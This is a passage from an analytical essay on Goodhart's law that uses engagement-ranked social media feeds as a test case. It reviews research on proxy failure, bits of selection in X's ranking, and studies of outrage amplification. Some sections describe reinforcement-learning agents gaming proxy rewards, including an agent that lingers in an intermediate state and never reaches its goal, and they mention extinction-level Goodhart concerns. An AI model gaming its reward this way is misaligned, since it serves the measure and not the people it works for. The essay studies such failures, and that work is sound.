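If welfare and error follow bell curves of equal width, a proxy score of 10 most likely comes from a welfare of 5 and an error of 5. That combination is tens of billions of times likelier than a welfare of 0 and an error of 10, because one deviation of 10 is much rarer than two deviations of 5. With heavier tails, the uneven combination can be likelier, and it is almost four times as likely if the probability of a value x is proportional to e^(−√x). A very high score then usually comes almost entirely from welfare or almost entirely from error.

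If the proxy's error has a heavy tail and welfare has a light one, extreme scores are nearly all error. As optimization increases, expected welfare may rise at first, but it eventually falls back to the average for options picked at random. If the error has a tail lighter than an exponential curve, expected welfare keeps rising toward the best available.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how much selection it takes before a proxy stops helping. In one of their cases, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which huge values are rare but not absurdly so. Their rule of thumb is that if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of options than

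√(1/ρ² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, selection could do harm once a platform keeps less than about the top 49% of options, which is only about one bit of selection. To safely keep only the top 1%, a platform would need a correlation of 0.99995. In another case, where the goal also follows a power law but with a thinner tail, the harm doesn't appear until about 22 bits of selection, or keeping one option in four million.

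These results give only limited support to the view that failure needs extreme optimization. Even extreme optimization does no harm if errors are light-tailed, but mild optimization can be too much if they are heavy-tailed. As long as the error is independent of welfare, though, hard selection can't push expected welfare below that of random picks. This rules out the worst outcomes, but independence is a strong assumption for a feed.

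### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world in which people care about several attributes and a machine maximizes a score that counts only some of them.

One of their examples is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer builds the proxy from revenue and quality alone. Suppose revenue and quality both start at 1 and the other two at 7, as they might in a chronological feed.

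| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises until the four attributes are equal and then falls. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers utility by almost 1.9, because it removes all the remaining diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about such worlds. The first is that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. The second concerns a condition called *compactness*: for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever without utility falling below that level. By this theorem, compactness holds exactly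 when, for every proxy that omits an attribute and every level of utility, optimization ends below that level as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it can hold even when the omitted attribute can't fall far enough to do much damage. In one example, utility is happiness plus beauty, and a machine that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a slight improvement if the world started with 2 of each, but a loss of almost a third of its utility if it started with 3 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, and a proxy can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can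 get.

Neth proposes a condition he calls *Actual Balance*. It holds if some attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Suppose a feed's proxy leaves out sleep. If no feed could make up for never sleeping, Actual Balance holds, and fully maximizing the proxy would leave the user worse off than she is now.

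This seems a reasonable assumption about a human life, and it supports the view that complete optimization is dangerous. But these results cover only where optimization ends, so they don't show how soon the damage starts. Neth points out that true utility may rise for a while or fall immediately. The model also assumes that every improvement uses up some scarce resource, whereas a real platform may be able to make some improvements, such as removing spam, before it has to sacrifice anything people value.

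### A turning point in simulated agents

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues looked for the turning point by experiment, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring it the most reward. They built small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and gave each a true reward. They then made a series of proxy rewards, each less like the true reward than the last, and trained agents on the proxies with increasing amounts of optimization.

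In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization continued. The drop was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward, and it was less severe for short-sighted agents, which give little weight to later rewards. That last finding is mildly reassuring about feeds that rank posts by the next click or reply.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry. They represent the agent's possible ways of behaving as points in a solid with flat sides. The proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in some direction, and the agent moves in the proxy's direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward also rises at first. When the agent reaches a side of the solid, it can still raise the proxy by moving along that side, but this may lower the true reward. The true reward could start falling at each new side the agent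 reaches, so more optimization makes a drop more likely.

They also devised an early-stopping rule, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Researchers have since focused more on similar curves in language models.

These experiments support the prediction that proxies usually help before they hurt, but not the idea that only a superhuman optimizer can go past the turning point. An ordinary computer can fully maximize a reward on a 14-by-14 grid. Optimization in these worlds was extreme only in the sense that the agent had found the best available option, which a weak optimizer can do when there are few options.

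### What the view predicts for feeds

If degenerate outcomes need extreme optimization, feeds should produce many shortfalls, few declines and no degenerate outcomes. Users should often say they would prefer a different feed, because engagement is a noisy measure of what they want. But when a company improves its engagement predictions, users should usually be slightly better off. Any declines should appear first among the heaviest users, whose behaviour is furthest from the range in which engagement and welfare were correlated.

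The amounts of selection seem to fit this prediction. X picks 50 posts from a few thousand candidates, which is about six bits of selection. A team that compared 1,000 versions of the ranking and kept the most engaging would add ten more. In the circle example, that would put the platform near the point where welfare peaks and far from the point where it vanishes. But this comparison is rough, because the radius of the circle was arbitrary, and a team that builds each version on the last successful one can get much further than one that draws versions at random.

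Defenders of the view also need to say how much optimization counts as extreme. Otherwise they could explain away any decline by saying that the platform optimized too hard. The AI safety researcher Vojtěch Kovařík has raised a similar problem with what he calls *extinction-level Goodhart's law*, the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. This could mean that each imperfect goal has its own fatal amount of optimization, or that a single amount is fatal for all of them. If each goal has its own amount, the safety of one proxy at a given strength of optimization is little evidence that another proxy is safe at that strength.

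Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because it depends on how the errors in the score are distributed, and finding that out would require knowing the true goal well enough to write it down. They conclude that strong optimization of general-purpose AI will plausibly do harm by default, and that developers should limit how strongly they optimize. The breaking point may still be far off, but a company can't be confident of staying below it just because its optimization is ordinary.

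### How little pressure some failures need

The main reply to this view is that causal and adversarial failures can start under light optimization. Manheim and Garrabrant agree that Goodhart effects matter more the harder the proxy is optimized. But they note that causal failure can happen even if the company understood the original relationship perfectly, because its own actions change it. For example, a wind-speed model may be accurate until someone uses it to place so many windmills that they slow the wind.

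Adversarial failure can take even less optimization by the platform, because other people supply some of it. Suppose a platform's engagement measure is welfare plus provocation, and a seller of diet pills makes sure that her most provocative posts are also the ones that sell the most pills. Provocation and sales needn't be related across all the posts she could have written, but when the platform selects for engagement, it promotes her most provocative posts and so also selects for pill sales. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, even weak selection by the seller is enough to make the platform's selection serve her goals.

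The seller's strategy also breaks the assumption that errors are independent of welfare. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which the proxy tends to overrate the worst options the most. Welfare averages 1 and can't go below 0. For one choice of their parameters (shape 3, scale 1), about one in 400 options scores above 20 on the proxy, and their formula puts the average welfare of those options at about 1/400. Less than nine bits of selection can therefore remove nearly all of the average welfare. They chose this relationship to make the mathematics work, so their result doesn't show that any feed has errors like this.

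El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation is closer to a feed. A simulated user has a fixed taste, but what she wants at any moment drifts toward what the algorithm has already shown her. After each item, she indicates how she would like the next one to differ. The company chooses among algorithms that vary only in how far they move in response. It tests them on a model of the user in which her own taste counts as much as 50 past items. Her taste actually counts only as much as five, so the company has underestimated how easily she gets hooked.

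In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 candidates and picked the one with the best test score. Across the candidates, the test score and the user's real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which most companies would be happy with. The chosen candidate scored 61,099 in the test, but the real user's satisfaction was only 986. Another candidate would have given her 56,539, so about 17 bits of selection left her with 98% less satisfaction than that alternative. The simulation exaggerates the danger, because its satisfaction formula rewards near-perfect matches so heavily that a slightly worse match gives almost no satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider it compelling evidence about real systems.

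A small error in the proxy can also produce a degenerate outcome in a very simple environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 points for each step in the intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there, where it collects 5 points a step instead of about 0.1 and never reaches the goal. The agent doesn't need superhuman ability to find this strategy, because it has only a few options to compare. A dating app that earned a little from every message could have a similar reason to keep its users chatting.

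Finally, a proxy may be negatively correlated with welfare from the start. If the correlation in the first example were −0.5 instead of 0.5, picking the most engaging of ten rankings would lower expected welfare by 0.8 standard deviations, and picking the most engaging of 1,000 would lower it by 1.6. A company could miss this if engagement and welfare rise together over most of the feed but not in the part it is changing. For example, good posts may hold people's attention longer than dull ones, while the most engaging political arguments may be the most upsetting. In the two-selves model, too, welfare falls as soon as the platform starts to make its content more compulsive.

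A defender can accept all of this and reply that a decline from the first step may still stop well short of a degenerate outcome. The models that do lose nearly everything under weak selection depend on convenient assumptions, such as a user who can leave only when her impulsive self gives up control. But the defender can't rely on the number of bits alone, because even the 34 bits in the circle example correspond to 20 billion random draws, which an ordinary computer can make in an afternoon. A more plausible reason for feeds to be safe is that a ranking system can only decide which existing posts a person sees, and she can close the app. A much stronger optimizer might be able to change what she sees everywhere else or prevent her from leaving.

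## The view that commercial feeds are a poor test

The argument so far has assumed that feed designers wanted to serve users, chose engagement as a proxy for their welfare, and optimized it moderately hard. Both the designers' aim and the strength of the optimization are open to dispute. Feeds can't show how a welfare proxy fails if the companies only ever wanted attention, or what moderate optimization does if they optimized very hard.

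### If attention was what the company wanted

A platform that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer looking at it. If its managers want revenue, use watch time as a proxy for it, and find that the two rise together, their proxy has worked. Users who lose sleep are harmed in a way the company isn't, much like people who live downwind of a factory, and we don't usually call factory smoke an example of Goodhart's law. On this view, feeds show what happens when a company's incentives differ from its users' interests, but they reveal little about what happens when a designer tries to serve people using an imperfect measure of their welfare.

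The objection is right about part of what companies do. Kleinberg and colleagues divide a firm's aims into making users happier, which can benefit both sides, and extracting value from users. The objection blames extraction for the whole problem, but Kleinberg and colleagues also model a benevolent platform that extracts nothing, and it still misjudges users' welfare when it relies on engagement. They add that even someone who mainly blames profit needs a model of how users choose, because the effect of a profit motive on users depends on it.

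Companies have also treated engagement as evidence of what users value. In 2023, Twitter said its "For You" feed aimed to show people relevant tweets, and it described the ranking score as a direct prediction of relevance. The network that produced the score was trained to bring about likes, retweets and replies. In the May 2026 README for its published code, X likewise says it uses what a person has liked, replied to and shared to work out what is relevant to them. Companies have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, so these statements are weak evidence of their motives.

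The changes companies have made are better evidence. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell's *What are you optimizing for?* collects cases where companies modified real recommender systems to promote diversity, fairness, well-being, time well spent or factual accuracy. Facebook's 2018 change of target is a similar case. Companies usually have people label examples according to some value, then train a classifier on the labels. They have done this for one problem at a time and have seldom involved users. This looks like the behavior of businesses with mixed motives, which sometimes try to serve their users, but not very systematically.

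The profit motive hardly affects whether a proxy fails. If longer sessions stop being associated with greater satisfaction, that will happen at a charity that runs the same A/B tests as an advertising company. The motive matters a great deal for how an organization responds. If a survey finds that autoplay leaves people regretting their evenings, the charity would presumably turn it off, while the company might keep it for the revenue. Harm to users before the survey is therefore evidence about the proxy, while harm after it is mostly evidence about incentives. Commercial feeds can still serve as a test, but the revenue objection rules out counting any harm that a company knew about and chose to accept.

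### Better than random

The revenue objection depends on the assumption that companies could serve users better if they wanted to. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon doubt that this is so easy. They would like recommender systems to optimize for what users would want with more information and more time to think. They reason that companies would already be doing this if it were cheap and profitable. They conclude that it must be technically hard, and that the solution is a public good that no single company has enough reason to invest in.

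Someone who works on Netflix's recommender replied in the comments that they didn't know what it would mean for such a system to be aligned. The engineer argued that Netflix's and YouTube's systems were already aligned in the basic sense that people clearly prefer their recommendations to titles picked at random. Beyond that, the engineer saw no way to measure alignment, and therefore no way to tell whether anyone was making progress.

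Beating random choice is a very low bar. Suppose a viewer's welfare is 0 with random titles, rises to 8 as the system learns her tastes, and then drops to 6 as the company optimizes further. The engineer would still be right that she prefers the recommendations to random titles, even though the further optimization made her worse off. Another commenter wasn't sure that feeds clear even this bar, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted. That commenter's minimal test was whether a user is better off with the recommender than without it.

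The complaint about measurement is harder to answer, as Vendrov and Nixon's own estimate illustrates. They estimated that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. Assuming that aligned recommendations would make this time 1% better, they calculated an annual loss of a million quality-adjusted life years (one is a year lived in full health). The estimated loss depends on the 1% figure, which nobody had measured. Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. In 2021, after a commenter had gone through its sources, the essay gained a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

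Still, some aspects of welfare can be measured without one agreed measure. A commenter suggested asking Netflix users how much the service improves their lives and checking whether the answers vary with how much autoplay keeps them watching, which a company could do in a month.

A later comment, apparently from the same engineer, also bears on the revenue objection. Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not viewing, so it should be misaligned with its customers only if their own spending is too. People think more carefully about paying a monthly bill than about clicking, so renewals are a better proxy than hours watched. But this doesn't settle another case raised in the comment. If Netflix recommended the uplifting documentaries that people say they want, and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether they really preferred to be without Netflix.

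### Counting bits

Vendrov and Nixon called the effort behind feeds one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world, involving thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of global computing power. They meant this as a reason for concern, but it also counts against citing feeds as proof that *weak* optimization ruins a proxy. It would therefore be useful to estimate how strong the optimization is.

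Each bit halves the set of options, so a process that keeps only the best fraction f of them applies

log₂(1/f) bits of selection

In 2023, Twitter gathered about 1,500 candidate tweets each time a user opened the feed. If the user reads ten of them, the ranking has kept one in 150, which is about 7.2 bits of selection (log₂ 150).

Another way to measure the pressure is to draw n options at random, keep the one with the highest score, and ask how different the result is from a single random pick. Let u be the share of all options that score lower than the one kept. For a single random pick, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is here the average of the logarithm of that density:

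divergence = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

since the average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n. With n = 150 this gives 5.01 − 0.99, or about 4.0. The unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits, so the divergence is about 5.8 bits. It is smaller than 7.2 because the best of 150 random draws lands in the top 150th of all options only 63% of the time, whereas the top ten out of 1,500 are always in the top 150th. The formula also grows slowly. Ten times as many options adds only about 2.3 nats.

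By either measure, this is light optimization pressure. If predicted engagement follows a bell curve, the ten tweets the user sees average 2.8 standard deviations above the shortlist's mean.

X's newer documents give different sizes for the shortlist. *Phoenix*, the README for X's 2026 retrieval and ranking models, describes retrieval as narrowing millions of posts to hundreds in its text, but to thousands in a diagram. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the August 2026 shortlist at a few thousand, of which the user gets 35. X's main README gives no figure. The figures below use 3,000 for "a few thousand".

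| Step | Share kept | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: from 1,500 candidates to 10 read | 1 in 150 | 7.2 |
| 2026: from about 3,000 candidates to 35 shown | 1 in 86 | 6.4 |
| 2026, if the shortlist is only 500 | 1 in 14 | 3.8 |
| 2023: from 500 million daily tweets to 1,500 candidates | 1 in 333,000 | 18.3 |

So final ranking doesn't seem to have become more selective since 2023. It also gets less selective the longer someone scrolls within a session. A user who scrolls through 350 posts from a pool of 3,000 has seen more than one in nine of them, which is only about three bits of selection.

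The last row is much larger, and leaving it out would understate how strongly feeds select for engagement, because Twitter's retrieval step selected for it too. One of its models, Real Graph, predicted how likely two users were to interact, and Twitter included more tweets from authors with high scores. Adding the two 2023 steps gives 25.6 bits, which is equivalent to selecting one tweet in 50 million.

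But many of those bits go to selection that nobody objects to. If one tweet in a thousand is in a language the user reads and on a subject she cares about, finding those tweets takes ten of the 18 bits. Platforms also remove material for reasons other than engagement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) lists automated filters for nudity, coordinated fake accounts and public health misinformation, among other things. The Netflix engineer's comparison is persuasive because of this part of the process, since a random post from all of Twitter would be useless to almost everyone.

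The count also depends on what one calls an outcome. A shortlist of 1,500 tweets contains about 10²⁵ different sets of ten, so choosing one particular set takes 84 bits. That would be extreme optimization if the software searched through the sets for one that worked especially well, such as a sequence in which each post made the reader more anxious to see the next. X's 2026 ranking model can't do that, so the 84 bits are the total for ten fairly ordinary choices. By design, candidate posts don't affect each other's scores, and the later step that spreads similar posts apart mostly reduces repetition.

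### What the count leaves out

A bit count measures how many options a process rejects, but not how accurately it ranks them. Suppose a platform keeps the top one in 150 posts by predicted engagement, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with what users actually do. The posts it keeps will average 0.84 standard deviations above the rest on actual engagement (0.3 × 2.8). If a better model raises the correlation to 0.6, they will average 1.68. The bit count stays at 7.2 even though the platform's real pressure on behaviour has doubled.

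Much of the recent effort has gone into better prediction. Twitter's 2023 ranker was a neural network with about 48 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It took thousands of features as input, and Twitter trained it continuously on users' interactions. According to X's 2026 README, the company has removed every hand-designed feature. A transformer adapted from Grok-1, xAI's openly released language model, now learns from each user's past activity. Elon Musk dates the change to November 2025 and, according to Social Media Today, says the feed has been "purely AI" since then.

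The ranker in the demonstration version that X released has tables for users, posts and authors, each with a million entries of 128 numbers. That comes to 384 million numbers, eight times the size of the whole 2023 network. The comparison is loose, because the tables mostly store information about particular users, posts and authors, and the transformer that processes it takes up only three megabytes. X describes the production model as larger, with more layers and wider tables, and trains it continuously on live data, but neither README gives its size or reports how the switch affected engagement. Social Media Today was unsure that the results had improved.

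The clearest public evidence that recommender systems change behaviour comes from comparing them with an unranked feed. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, according to a summary in Nature Asia. People with the algorithmic feed engaged more. This result, from outside the company, matches Twitter's own earlier experiments.

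A/B tests add a different kind of pressure. If a company runs 500 tests in sequence, each comparing the current ranking with one modification, and each winner raises engagement by 0.1%, engagement ends up 65% higher. The tests apply at most 500 bits of selection, one for each choice between two versions, and no step looks drastic to the people taking it. This example is hypothetical, but platforms do revise their formulas often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed.

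Creators also select what to post. Someone who drafts eight openings for a post and publishes the most provocative has applied three bits of selection before the platform ranks anything, and she chose those eight by imitating posts that did well last week. The platform draws its shortlist from around 500 million posts a day, a population that earlier rounds of ranking have already shaped. A count of optimization that starts from random posts on today's X leaves out this earlier selection.

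The total number of bits would mean very little, because a bit used to choose between two nearly identical layouts affects a user less than a bit used to choose between a friend's photograph and a stranger's insult. The tally does show that the seven bits of the final ranking are only a small, visible part of the selection, at the end of a long process.

### What a feed cannot do

Much of people's fear of a strong optimizer is that it would plan, which has nothing to do with how many options it rejects. Participants in the discussion under Vendrov and Nixon's essay disagreed about whether recommender systems plan. One argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share, can carry out complex new sequences of actions toward a goal. Another replied that most such systems are better understood as repeating what worked before, with a few very large projects,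 such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, as possible exceptions. X's formula supports the sceptic's view, since it has no term for how a user's tastes will change.

But effects can last without anyone planning them. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people with the algorithmic feed moved toward more conservative policy priorities and tended to follow conservative activists. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed little about their views or whom they followed. Followed accounts supply many of a user's candidate posts, so the current ranking helps determine which posts are available to rank later. A feed that drifts with short-term engagement is less dangerous than a planner that could steer this process toward a chosen end, but it isn't harmless.

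A ranking system also doesn't write the posts. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their comparison with a party host by imagining one who can bioengineer the chips to maximize how many a guest eats. They admit this stretches the metaphor, but think it fits because a platform has nearly that much control when it can choose from so much content. If posts' scores follow a bell curve, though, selection seems to fall well short of engineering. The best of 1,500 random posts would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of 500 million about 6.0, so a pool more than 300,000 times larger less than doubles the result. Someone who could design a post from scratch wouldn't face that ceiling, though they might face a different one.

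Generated content weakens this limit. Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of AI-generated short videos in September 2025, but people still wrote the prompts, so the platforms were mostly choosing among videos that somebody had asked for. If a company instead trained a generator directly on engagement and had it make each video for one viewer, the feed would no longer be limited to what already exists, and evidence from today's feeds would be a poor guide to the result.

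A feed also acts only through an app. It can send notifications and suggest accounts to follow, but it can't rearrange a user's job, friendships or house so that scrolling becomes the best option left. People still go to bed and cancel subscriptions, which limits how high engagement can go.

The software applies only modest pressure when someone opens the app. It sorts existing posts by what that person will probably do next, and most of the shortlist would have been tolerable anyway. But substantial pressure has built up beforehand through years of tests, models that learn continuously from hundreds of millions of people, and creators who study the results. It is fair to call this optimization ordinary, though not weak, since any large company can buy it.

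If engagement ranking has made people worse off, the harm didn't require superhuman optimization, since thousands of employees tuned the feeds by running A/B tests. But that finding wouldn't show that a few bits of optimization are enough to cause harm. If feeds never came near a degenerate outcome, that is reassuring mainly about optimizers that choose from a list and can't act outside the app.

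## Does engagement ranking amplify outrage that users do not want?

A researcher who wants to learn whether engagement ranking itself makes people worse off has to change the ranking and leave the rest of the platform alone. Comparing two feeds on the same platform comes much closer to this than paying people to quit Facebook, because people who quit also lose their friends' photographs and their neighbourhood groups.

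Many of these comparisons test the complaint that a formula rewarding predicted replies will show people more anger than they would otherwise see, because angry political posts draw replies. The effect on welfare also depends on whether people want to see that anger. Some people enjoy a political quarrel, and others would rather know about an injustice even though it makes them angry, so a feed that raises anger isn't necessarily worse for its users.

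### Two feeds for the same user

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to test whether engagement ranking amplifies outrage and whether users want to see it. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed, while an overlay kept the user from reading them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and reported, for each one, the emotions they saw in it, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile toward an opposing political group, and how the tweet made them feel about their own out-group, the side they don't belong to.

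The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Users' answers about the tweets | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
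| Author's hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about her own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking amplified outrage. In the engagement feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward an out-group, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. These figures rely on readers' judgments, which their own politics could have distorted, but the language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets with similar results. Even without engagement ranking, more than half the political tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow expressed anger.

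The engagement feed made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Twitter tested its rankings for whether users came back, but those tests evidently had not screened out anger. Given these tests, Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because people presumably come back to things that make them feel good.

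The last two rows of the table bear on what users want, and each is misleading without the other. Users slightly preferred the selection made by Twitter's algorithm as a whole to a feed without it (+0.06), but they rated its selection of political tweets lower (−0.18). If a third of the tweets in both feeds were political, and we treat the two figures as if they were on the same scale, users must have rated the other tweets about 0.18 higher in the engagement feed. That gain is about the same size as the drop for political tweets, and the overall average rose because there were twice as many non-political tweets.

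Switching from a chronological feed to an engagement-ranked one did not make the feed worse overall, as measured by users' stated preferences. It did so only for political tweets, where selecting for engagement gave users a worse set than showing the latest ones. This is the pattern in which engagement and value rise together over most of the feed, but value falls as engagement rises in one part of it.

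Still, a gain of 0.06 in stated preference is very small for so much optimization. If engagement and stated preference both followed bell curves, choosing the top ten of 1,500 tweets would raise predicted engagement by about 2.8 standard deviations, so a 0.06 gain in stated preference would imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between them. The true correlation is probably higher, because the gain is measured against the chronological feed rather than a random sample of Twitter's shortlist. The chronological feed contains only accounts the user chose to follow, which makes it a hard baseline to beat.

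The survey also differs from ordinary use. Participants judged every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past, and the study did not alter their own feeds. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%).

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues asked users about every tweet and used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This kept about half of the tweets, which is only one bit of selection.

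Tweets in the stated-preference feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in the engagement feed, and their readers' emotions differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile. These results are more informative than the feed's higher ratings, which were guaranteed because the researchers used those ratings to build it. The results show that users, when asked, would have left out much of the anger in the engagement feed.

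Almost all of the reduction in hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. So users wanted less outrage, but mainly less of the outrage directed at their own side. The new feed also did not detectably improve readers' opinions of the other side compared with the engagement feed.

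Engagement ranking raised the share of political tweets from the reader's out-group from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%, perhaps partly because people stop to argue. A feed built on stated preferences would reverse this change. Whether that benefits the user depends on what counts as her welfare. She would be more comfortable and get what she asked for, but she might understand her opponents less well. Milli and colleagues point out that people might accept civil posts from the other side if any were available, and Twitter had already selected half the tweets in their small pool for engagement. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the stated-preference feed's extra tilt toward the reader's own side.

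The side effect may be limited to politics. Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement on Facebook showed people more posts by members of their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. Many people apparently favour their own party deliberately but their own race or religion unintentionally.

Other research compares recommendations based on what people actually choose with recommendations based on what they would ideally choose. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports that people are more likely to give in to articles recommended on the basis of their actual preferences, and enjoy reading them more. But they also feel that their time was less well spent, would pay less for the service and are less inclined to use it again. Anyone who thinks welfare is pleasant experience can therefore deny that these recommendations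 left users worse off, though the other measures indicate that they did. The company should also worry that users are less inclined to return, since a reader who doesn't return produces no engagement.

### Replies to people one disagrees with

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users what they care about in life, whereas asking about single tweets captures passing wants. The survey, run in September and October 2024, covered 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, which psychologists have tested across many cultures. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from each user's feeds.

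The researchers looked at all recent posts from the accounts a user followed and worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in her "For You" feed. They then compared the feed's ranking of the values with her own. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −1 that one reversed the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
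|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts she follows | no party difference | no party difference | 0.30 |
| Posts she reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 | |
| Posts she likes | 0.25 | 0.22 | |
| Posts she replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 | |
| What the "For You" feed amplifies | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

People follow accounts that roughly share their values, and they like and repost posts that do too. X's algorithm then tilts the selection slightly against those values. In a second, preregistered study, Epstein and colleagues found the same gap between the parties, with a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch is therefore fairly well established for Democrats, but there may be none for Republicans.

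The last row describes only the direction of the algorithm's tilt. If the accounts a user follows match her values and the algorithm shifts her feed slightly away from those values, most of what she sees from those accounts may still suit her. The values that X amplified most were following rules, the security of society, and tradition, and those it demoted most included caring and dependability, so the tilt is not simply toward outrage. A frightening crime story and a cheerful post about a village festival could both express values that X amplified.

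Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. People often reply to object, and replies can strongly influence what the feed selects even though they made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study's data. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply carried up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that weight, replies would supply about two-thirds of the weighted total if every other action were a like. With the weights X released in August 2026, where a reply counts ten times as much as a like, they would still supply about 42%.

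This appealing explanation rests on very little behavioural data. The researchers had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. They say that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. X could do so fairly simply by lowering the reply weight for a random group of users and checking whether the values in their feeds moved closer to the users' own.

Stanford University's publicity article, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the paper. It says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although the likes and reposts in the study went mostly to posts that matched people's values. It also claims that as the algorithm gets better at interpreting a user's behaviour, its choices match what she cares about less and less. Epstein and colleagues studied one algorithm over two months and didn't compare it with a weaker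 or stronger version, so their data can't show whether the mismatch grows as the algorithm improves.

If a feed that fits people's stated values would be better for them, these findings show that engagement ranking falls short, because another ranking of the same accounts' posts could have avoided the tilt toward outrage. Similarly, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when people configure a feed around values they choose, its order is uncorrelated with the engagement feed's.

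### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested how a different feed would affect people who used it for a week, which surveys of existing feeds can't show. They did this without the cooperation of the platform X by writing a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and reordered it before the user saw it. A language model scored every political post on eight kinds of hostility, including contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and distrust of people in general. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight.

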